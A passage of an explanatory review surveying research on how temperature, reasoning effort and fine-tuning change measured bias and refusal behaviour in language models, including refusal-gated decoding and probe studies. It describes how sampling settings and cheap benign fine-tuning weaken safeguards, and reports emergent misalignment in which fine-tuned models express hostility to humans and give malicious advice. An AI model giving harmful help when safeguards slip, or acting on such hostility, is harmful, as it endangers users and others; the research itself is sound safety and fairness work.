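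*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in a Nepali setting. The models' average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1, but bias in text that they completed themselves rose and fell with no steady trend.

The largest effects come from code generation. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) asked four older models to write programs for 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for financial aid, and measured how many used traits like race or age improperly. The researchers varied the temperature and, separately, added a prompt that asked the model to think step by step and ensure fairness, with or without a sentence casting it as a fair and impartial developer.

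| Model | Usual prompt, temperature 1.0 | Usual prompt, temperature 0.2 | Fairness instruction | Fairness instruction and role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| codechat-bison | 40% | 19% | 56% | 49% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28% | 65% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 39% | – | 49% |

(The missing figure is one that the paper appears to have copied from another table by mistake. Two of its results for intermediate temperatures also look wrong, because the score for a single trait is higher than the overall score.)

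Lowering the temperature more than doubled CodeLlama's bias score and halved codechat-bison's. CodeLlama's result may seem odd because if a model had only two options and chose the biased one 28% of the time, a lower temperature would make that choice rarer. But the single most likely program can still be biased if the unbiased programs differ from each other more than the biased ones do, as with the model in the previous section that split its approvals between "Yes" and "Certainly". The paper doesn't test this explanation.

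Other decoding settings can also vary when the temperature is fixed. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested three diffusion language models, including LLaDA. They kept the temperature at or near zero and varied the number of tokens the model filled in at once, the order in which it filled them in, and the block size. Users might well change these settings to get faster answers. Each question named two people, and half of the questions gave too little information to tell which person was the right answer. For those questions, the bias score measures how often the model picked the stereotyped person rather than the other.

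Across 24 combinations of settings, each model's bias scores varied by more than 40%, and the models' ranking by bias often changed. Some of the fastest settings made one model, Dream, fail to give a usable answer so often that its scores there are unreliable, while the two LLaDA models were less affected. Further training to reduce bias lowered the scores on average, but most of the variation between settings remained.

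### System prompts and fairness instructions

In the code study, adding a fairness instruction lowered CodeLlama's bias score by 3 points but raised the other three models' scores by up to 15. Changing the temperature shifted scores by 2 to 37 points. For CodeLlama, temperature had a much larger effect than the instruction, while for GPT-3.5 Turbo the two effects were similar.

A similar failure occurs in mortgage lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took real mortgage applications and changed only the neighbourhood, from a mostly white area to a similar but mostly minority one. It ran 8,373 such pairs through four open-weight models with four kinds of prompt, including a mild request to avoid bias and an explicit instruction to ignore demographics. These requests did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. Across the models,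 they widened the gap in denials for "other" reasons, which are especially hard for an applicant to contest. Lenders should therefore test the effect of adding a fairness instruction to a prompt, as they would for any other change.

Measured bias also depends on where information appears in the prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic information either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and compared how they described different groups. Bias was higher when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference tended to be greater in larger models. Many products put a user's details into the system prompt, so a standard test that puts everything in the user's message may understate their bias.

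Some image generators use a language model to interpret the user's request, and that model's default system prompt can affect the result. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the model's internal representation of the text. When the researchers converted that representation back into text, a much smaller share of the words were demographically loaded.

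An instruction can have a very large effect if it specifies the answer closely enough. When Ren and colleagues applied FairToT, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average variance between groups on one dataset fell from above 0.11 to about 0.0001. No temperature change in these studies had nearly as large an effect. But FairToT shows the model every version of the sentence and asks for equal numbers, while a normal moderation system processes one post at a time.

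### Is a lower temperature fairer?

Lowering the temperature does not consistently reduce measured bias across models. At lower temperatures, GPT-2's sentences showed negative regard less often and codechat-bison wrote biased code less often, but CodeLlama wrote more biased code and GPT-OSS-20B's pronouns followed stereotypes more closely. The newer studies don't favour either direction clearly enough to set the older ones aside.

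The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The same change in temperature can make a model look fairer on one measure and less fair on another, as the earlier example of negative remarks showed. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between models. A low temperature favours whatever a model is most likely to produce, which for some models and tasks is the biased answer.

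The studies agree that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable. This is a kind of fairness, because two people with identical applications should get the same result. But it does not help a group that the model slightly disfavours, and it can turn a slight disadvantage into certain rejection, as in the earlier hiring examples.

The evidence is weakest for high-stakes uses such as hiring and medicine. The large changes in measured bias come from older or smaller models, and the recent hiring and medical studies mostly measured random variation in outputs, or bias at a single setting. None of them measured how the gap between groups changes with temperature in a leading 2026 model. Nobody yet knows whether lowering the temperature of such a model would help or harm a particular group, so a deployer would have to test this on the actual task.

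## Experiments on decoding settings and refusals

Temperature affects refusals more consistently than it affects measured bias. In every model covered by two recent studies, a higher temperature made refusal decisions less stable. The size of the effect varies widely, though, and some of it comes from the programs researchers use to decide what counts as a refusal.

### Twenty answers to the same request

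Most safety tests send each request once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests from four open-weight models. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion weights. Larsen used temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, so a new seed gives a new sample. Top-p and top-k were off.

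Another language model, acting as a judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. To summarise the labels for a request, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / (total number of answers)

For example, one request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 fully compliant ones. The most common label was "partial", so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that gave dangerous instructions all 20 times would score a perfect 1.

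Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of requests got different labels in different runs. Many of these flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure covers only requests that a model answered fully in some runs but not in others.

The next table gives the flip rate among the five answers at each temperature.

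| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

More answers per request would reveal more flips, so these rates aren't comparable with those from studies that used a different number.

Many of the unstable requests concerned copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that about 100 of the 112 related to copyright were unstable, compared with about 26 of the 118 on hacking and none of the 15 on self-harm. The models fully complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Whether it is harmful to reproduce a text depends on the text and the purpose, so safety training may give a model less clear guidance on copyright than on self-harm. Hacking requests were also unstable more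 often than requests overall, at 22% compared with at most 14.3% for any of the four models.

### How much of this is judge error

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers in the four-model comparison. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same answer different labels. Larsen checked for this using the greedy answers. These sometimes differ between runs because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but when all five answers to a request are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Llama gave five identical answers to 643 requests, and the judge labelled only one of those sets inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently.

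Judge error therefore explains at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. If the judge was equally unreliable on the requests that Larsen couldn't check, its errors would explain about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of about 45 flips, so random labelling errors are a poor explanation for the rise in Llama's flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6%.

The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the overall flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% instead of 27.3%. Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for two models using only the answers on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judges tend to disagree about borderline answers, which often come from requests where the model's behavior really does vary, so the drop doesn't mean that a third of the flips were errors.

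### Why compliance was lowest at temperature 1

Only 3.0% of answers complied fully at temperature 1, the lowest rate at any temperature, even though decisions were least stable there. Larsen suggests that some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. This is plausible because no cut-off removed rare tokens, but the results can't confirm it because the judge had no label for garbled text.

Another possible reason is that raising the temperature evens out a model's choices, so it more often refuses requests it usually answers and answers requests it usually refuses. Suppose a model with greedy decoding answers 6 out of 100 requests. At temperature 1, it answers each of those six 60% of the time, answers each of four others 10% of the time, and still refuses the remaining 90. The average number of answers falls from 6 to 4, while the number of requests it sometimes answers and sometimes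 refuses rises from 0 to 10. Copyright requests could easily produce this pattern because the models answered them so often.

A low average compliance rate is not very reassuring if users can try again, as the earlier arithmetic showed. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 (13%) of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and request.

### How many answers a test needs

Larsen used the Llama results to estimate how often a small sample of answers gives the same verdict (the most common label) as the full set. The full set is five answers at a single temperature, or 20 when the four temperatures are combined.

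| Answers per request | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | full set | full set | full set | full set | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

To get above 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one answer with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, five at higher ones and ten when combining temperatures. These numbers are probably too low, because each small sample comes from the same answers that determine the verdict. A single greedy answer is also a reliable guide only to greedy decoding, so it can't show what the model will do at temperature 1.

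For safety, the most common label is often the wrong thing to measure. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to a request, the most common label is "refusal", and a tester who samples three answers has only a 14% chance of seeing a failure. A tester needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 299 if the failure rate is 1%. Few testers could collect this many answers for every request, but they could do it for a small number of the most dangerous ones.

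### A way to keep refusals at high temperatures

Howard and colleagues note that researchers found in 2023 that changing decoding settings alone could weaken the safeguards of open models. Their own work measures the problem and offers a remedy. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven open-weight models, including one with 27 billion weights, and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. They then took ten samples for each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

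Some refusals were unreliable even at temperature 1. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got a coherent non-refusal in at least one of the ten samples. The largest model was no safer than the rest. On the biggest set of prompts, it kept 94.5% of its refusals at temperature 1 and 84.0% at temperature 2, the worst result of the seven models.

The remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses the greedy answer to decide whether to sample at all:

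1. The model processes the prompt, and the software stores the results so that it doesn't have to repeat this work.
2. The model begins a greedy answer. After each of the first three tokens, the software compares the text with a list of common openings for refusals. "I" passes, for example, because it could become "I cannot".
3. If the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the software throws it away and samples a new answer at the user's chosen temperature.
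4. If the text still matches after three tokens, the model continues the greedy answer. The user receives this answer if it still matches when it is complete. If it stops matching at any point, the software discards it and samples a new one, as in step 3.

The short check works because you can usually recognize a refusal from its first few tokens. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". Howard and colleagues built the list from standard refusal openings and added 2 to 20 more for each model, which they found in its answers to a separate set of prompts.

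At temperature 2, the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts that the model didn't refuse, the median response took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Generating a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the time. Answers in this experiment were at most 128 tokens long, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer ones. The software discards the greedy text before it samples, so users keep the variety of a high temperature.

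Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with unusual wording. The software failed to detect 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and sampled new answers to those prompts. Most of the new answers were also refusals, so the model lost only 4.3% of its refusals.

The method protects only the systems whose operators choose to run it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and wants fewer refusals can leave it out. The method also preserves a model's greedy refusals whether they are right or wrong. If the model refuses a harmless question under greedy decoding, the user will get that refusal at every temperature, and if it answers a dangerous one, the method does nothing. For example, with Llama at temperature 2, the method raised the share of refusals preserved from about 92% to at least 98.5% on all three sets of prompts, but the share of prompts handled correctly rose by only one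 or two percentage points.

### Larger models

There is much less evidence on the leading commercial models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models harmless prompts they had refused, repeating each prompt four more times at the models' default settings. The share of prompts that got both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on how answers are counted when the two judges disagreed. Under the most permissive rule, the share ranged from 21.8% to 34.5% across the models.

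Large models are evidently inconsistent too. But Jordan's prompts were harmless and the settings stayed the same, so the results don't show whether a higher temperature would make a leading model give more dangerous answers.

Commercial models often have a separate filter in addition to their own refusals. When Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, the model refused 790 and a filter blocked another 794. A filter that reads the user's request works the same way at any model temperature. Someone who runs an open-weight model has no such filter unless they add one.

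### Reasoning effort

Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists five levels of reasoning effort for the model, from "low" to "max". This setting has partly replaced temperature as users' main control.

More reasoning can lead to fewer refusals. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as taking over a colleague's job, and on risky requests unrelated to power. The odds of a refusal at the first reasoning effort level tested were 0.31 times what they were with reasoning off, and at the second level they were 0.21 times. A 20% chance of refusal with reasoning off would therefore drop to about 7% at the first level and 5% at the second.

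Results varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. At the second level, Grok 4.3's refusal rate for requests to take power from someone else fell by 41 percentage points, while three of the other models changed by at most one point. A drop in refusals isn't necessarily bad, since many of these requests are ordinary office politics.

In other cases, more reasoning makes a model safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different places. With no extra text added, the model responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Reasoning probably helps here because the model has to work out what the user wants.

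When a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless, reasoning seems to matter less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that switching between standard and reasoning modes changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of rule-breaking requests in standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking, a difference about as large as its margin of error. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, though extended thinking raised the rate.

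Models also differ on the same requests, so the type of request can't explain everything. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open-weight models thousands of harmful and harmless prompts with reasoning on and off. They took 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and compared the majority decisions. Between 70% and 97% of these decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three became more willing to answer in general, including when they shouldn't, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious overall.

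Ri and colleagues also found that the decision forms very early. A simple program could predict with 76% to 88% accuracy whether a model would refuse, based on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. Once the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. However, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some borderline prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to different decisions in models that had learned to reason by imitating stronger ones.

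Testers should also check how much reasoning a model actually does. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, set three different limits on GPT-5.1's reasoning, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The model used 116 to 118 tokens on average at all three, because the service used in the study converted the limits into effort levels. A safety test that found no difference between those settings would have compared the same configuration three times.

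Reasoning effort might also change which users get refused. Martorell and colleagues' main experiment tested 24 models with reasoning off. The odds of a refusal were 1.36 to 1.53 times as high for users from China as for users from the US, depending on the type of request. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with reasoning on, although many deployed models reason by default.

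## What fine-tuning does to refusals and to measured bias

Fine-tuning changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, while temperature and cut-offs change only how the software uses those scores to draw tokens. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model always answer a request that it used to always refuse, even when the new training data contain nothing harmful.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, it answered the same request with a numbered plan. When they trained it on school maths problems instead, it still refused.

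### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each token in an example answer more probable after the text before it. In most ordinary datasets, nearly every answer starts on the task immediately. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of helpful openings and does nothing to maintain the probability of refusal openings such as "I'm sorry".

The opening of an answer matters because safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits this idea to Qi and colleagues. It is consistent with Howard and colleagues' use of stock phrases to recognise refusals.

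In the earlier refusal example, a margin of 4 meant that the model complied 1.8% of the time at temperature 1. If fine-tuning cuts the margin to 1, the model complies 27% of the time at that temperature. It still always refuses under greedy decoding (temperature zero), so a test run that way would not detect the change. If the margin falls to −1, the model always complies under greedy decoding, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the compliance rate from 73% to 88%.

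### The same recipe with different results

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to study ways of preventing this damage, but first had to find out how reliably they could measure it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they used LoRA to fine-tune two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions of the datasets without any safety-related questions, each with 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each dataset with five random seeds, going through the data five times and saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass. This gave 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment added 50.

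SORRY-Bench tested the checkpoints with 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, ranging from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. A separate model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did.

Harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets, and later passes kept it there or raised it further. The exact score varied a good deal with the random seed, which controls only chance details of the training. After four passes through Dolly, Llama could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Someone who compared two models after training each only once could easily mistake a gap like this for a real difference in safety.

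Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but temperature had no visible effect on Mistral's. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with a single fine-tuned copy might have found a higher score at zero.

In a further experiment, Llama wrote its own answers to the questions in both datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those. This did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, the model was safer than at the start, but it ended up slightly less safe than it began. Most of the damage therefore comes from training on answers that differ from the ones the model would have given, and little of it from the process of fine-tuning itself.

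Answers classed as "harmful" can be very different from each other. When Llama was asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, it gave a rambling prediction about the economy, which the judge counted as helping with the request, while Mistral gave a list of insults. Fraser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's hate-speech answers, but changed the average much less for Llama.

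The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral AI published without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

### Which data do the damage

Cao and colleagues avoid this problem because most of the eight chat models they started from rarely complied with harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model (8 to 32 billion weights) with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three seeds, and recorded how often the greedy answer complied with a harmful request. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

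| Model | Compliance before | After, where refusals weakened | After, in the other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 versions) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
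| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |

Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended mostly on the type of data. Alpaca, Dolly and a set of coding instructions weakened them in most versions. Maths problems and medical exam questions almost never did, though the maths problems raised OLMo's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Compliance also differed between random seeds, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

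These changes took only 1,600 examples per version and far less computing than the threshold at which EU law may treat a changed model as new. Full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets weakened refusals more than LoRA did, raising compliance to between 53.5% and 84.4% for Llama and between 40.6% and 70.8% for Qwen3 8B.

### Does the model forget what is harmful?

One explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple programs that classify a request from the model's internal state. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction, the probes should have failed.

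At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. They did so as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that the software adds to mark the start of the model's turn, the internal states for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. At this point, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

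The model computes the first token of its answer at this point, so the result supports the idea that fine-tuning changes how answers begin. It is still a correlation, because a probe can show that a model's state contains some information but not that the model uses it. Some change at this point is also normal, since a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, lost part of its separation there in every version, though its losses followed the refusals much less closely.

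Other work also provides evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes models forget what harm is. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could disrupt the path from recognising harm to refusing, while general ability declined only mildly. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what harm is. They also found that LoRA protects refusals at first, but less so as training continues. *DataShield* (2026) also concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves the perception of harm intact and makes the model more compliant in general.

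### Answer format and similarity to harmful data

Another explanation is that the format of the new answers weakens refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. But maths problems weakened refusals in only one of Cao and colleagues' eight models, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The experiment with Llama's own answers can't show whether format or content is responsible, because those answers matched the model's usual format as well as its usual content.

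Harmless examples may do more damage when they resemble harmful ones. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested this in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* with three models that answer spoken questions. They fine-tuned each model on harmless recordings, chosen either at random or for their closeness to harmful requests in the model's internal representation of sound.

Before fine-tuning, the Kimi-Audio model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the requests in one test. Training on a random quarter of a dataset raised this to 5.4%, and training on the closest quarter raised it to 58.1%. Choosing recordings by the meaning of their words produced the highest figure, 87.1%.

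The effect of similarity to harmful requests varies by model, however. For Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity in sound increased harmful answers more than similarity in meaning did. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings that sounded most like harmful requests reduced harmful answers from 7.7% to 2.9%. Training on random recordings raised the rate in most cases but lowered it in some. Developers could therefore screen training data by similarity, but they would first have to find out which kind matters for their model. Roh and colleagues found two remedies that reduced harmful answers to almost none: training on the recordings least like harmful requests, and adding a written safety instruction to the system prompt.

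Fine-tuning does not change the component of these audio models that turns sound into numbers, so the loss of safety must arise in the language model that receives those numbers. Roh and colleagues conclude that audio models still recognise harm but stop refusing, and suggest that text models lose both abilities. Later results from Cao and colleagues contradict that suggestion.

Forgetting is the weakest of these explanations. A shift in how answers begin explains more of the evidence, and the format and similarity of the data may affect how far that shift spreads. None of these explanations yet lets a developer reliably predict from a harmless dataset how it will affect a particular model.

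### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning sometimes changes much more than refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes an earlier case in which models trained only to write insecure code expressed hostility towards humans and gave malicious advice. This differs from benign fine-tuning because the training data are harmful, but a well-meaning firm could have bad examples in its data without noticing.

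Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which handles both text and images, on a narrow set of harmful examples. They then collected three answers to each of a set of unrelated prompts, had another model score them from 0 (fine) to 100 (severely misaligned), and kept the worst. In their main set-up, the average was 71 for questions about pictures and 41 for text alone. With the smallest LoRA adapter they tried, the averages were 39 for pictures and 1 for text, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong. Later training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. The study used one small model and one judge, so the gap between pictures and text may not be typical.

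Fine-tuning can cause misaligned answers even when the training examples are good, because behaviour that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. A doctor may ask a patient whether she is pregnant, but an employer interviewing her may not. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a 2026 paper, every training example was appropriate in its own context, so a firm checking them one at a time would have found nothing to remove. Fine-tuning still raised the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model, and on privacy from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

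### When fine-tuning leaves safety intact or improves it

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score fell. The service's log included a safety evaluation, so OpenAI was probably adding protections. During the experiment, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions, which they then had to leave out. Nobody has to run such checks on an open-weight model, and people who want to remove its safeguards can do so cheaply.

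The largest set of mixed results comes from *Efficiency vs. Alignment* by Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on two cleaned sets of conversations, using four low-compute methods. Two of these, LoRA and IA3, act inside the model. IA3 learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals. The other two, prompt-tuning and P-tuning, leave the model unchanged and train a sequence of artificial tokens that is added to the user's input.

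After copies that had broken down were discarded, 235 fine-tuned copies remained. On a test of 330 harmful requests, their share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 often improved safety, especially in Mistral, which had no specific safety training and gave only 55% safe answers before fine-tuning. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce safety. Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline.

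These results look much better than those of Cao and colleagues, possibly in part because of the data. Both conversation datasets contain quality-filtered answers from chat models, which are probably closer to what the four models would have written anyway. But when Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 copies on coding instructions, overall safety fell significantly.

These refusal experiments did not test any leading model of 2026, and the largest models they tested have about 32 billion weights.

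### Measured bias after fine-tuning

There is much less evidence on fairness than on refusals. The most systematic study is again by Taraghi and colleagues, who used 15,876 multiple-choice questions from the BBQ-Lite benchmark, covering nine kinds of bias, including age, race and religion. One question describes a boy and a girl who stay behind after a maths class, and asks who is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds details that settle the question.

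The benchmark measures accuracy and also calculates a bias score. Among the answers that name a person, let s be the share that match the stereotype. The lean is 2s − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if every such answer is stereotyped. For ambiguous questions,

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × lean

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" 90% of the time, and 60% of its other answers are stereotyped. The lean is 0.2 and the bias score is 0.02. If fine-tuning reduces accuracy to 60% and leaves the lean unchanged, the bias score rises to 0.08. The score quadruples because the model guesses four times as often, even though its guesses are no more stereotyped than before.

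Fairness got worse overall in the 235 fine-tuned copies, with Qwen changing least. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by at least 13 percentage points in the worst-affected quarter of all results, and by at least 30 points in the worst-affected quarter of Llama's results. On questions with a clear answer, accuracy also fell and measured bias increased. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning reduced accuracy on both kinds of question, while IA3 caused no significant decline on any of the measures.

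The losses were largest for questions about sexual orientation and nationality, two of the areas where the original models had done best. Gemma's bias score on ambiguous questions improved, but its accuracy fell markedly. Changes in safety were uncorrelated with changes in bias on ambiguous questions, so a developer can't use a refusal test to check for such bias.

Other studies found that fine-tuning reduced a gap between groups:

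- *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict people's answers in survey experiments. The difference in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups shrank by 10.6%.
- *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used models to make decisions from tables of data. Fine-tuned models were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons with models that had only seen some examples in the prompt.
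- Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, trained three families of models on the harmless part of a safety dataset. Bias fell for some groups that the original model had treated badly.

Training can also reduce bias when that is its aim. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports improvements for three models in all seven categories it tested. In *PRIDE* (2025), training a LoRA adapter significantly reduced bias against LGBTQ+ people, but training a sequence of ten prompt tokens did not.

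Some results show no clear direction. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no definite link between fairness and the size of the LoRA addition. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), a larger model, Llama 3 70B, mentioned Christianity and Islam less often after training on books, while a version of Gemini mentioned both more often.

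### How an imbalance in the data grows

A dataset can favour one group's views without anyone intending it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how training on such data affects a model. They used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three models on them.

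On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training examples. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model would side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either party. Always choosing the most probable answer could produce this effect, as the hiring examples showed for greedy decoding. But the effect remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so the training must be partly responsible. The exaggeration was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

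A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced dataset brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, no matter how strongly they had favored one. Training on a balanced set of paired preferred and rejected answers left the models close to where they had started. With this method, undoing a strong preference for one party required a clear majority of examples from the other side.

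Errors in the training prompts can make a model more biased. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the model's own reasoning about the same 8,978 questions. One copy was trained on the questions as written, and the other on versions containing language learners' errors. The copy trained on the errors was significantly more biased afterwards, even on questions without errors.

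Training a model on its own text did fairly little harm to refusals in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, but it may harm fairness. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained models on biographies the models had generated. The gaps between demographic groups widened even as the models got better at predicting text, so a developer who watched only the usual training scores would have seen an improvement.

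### Quantization and pruning

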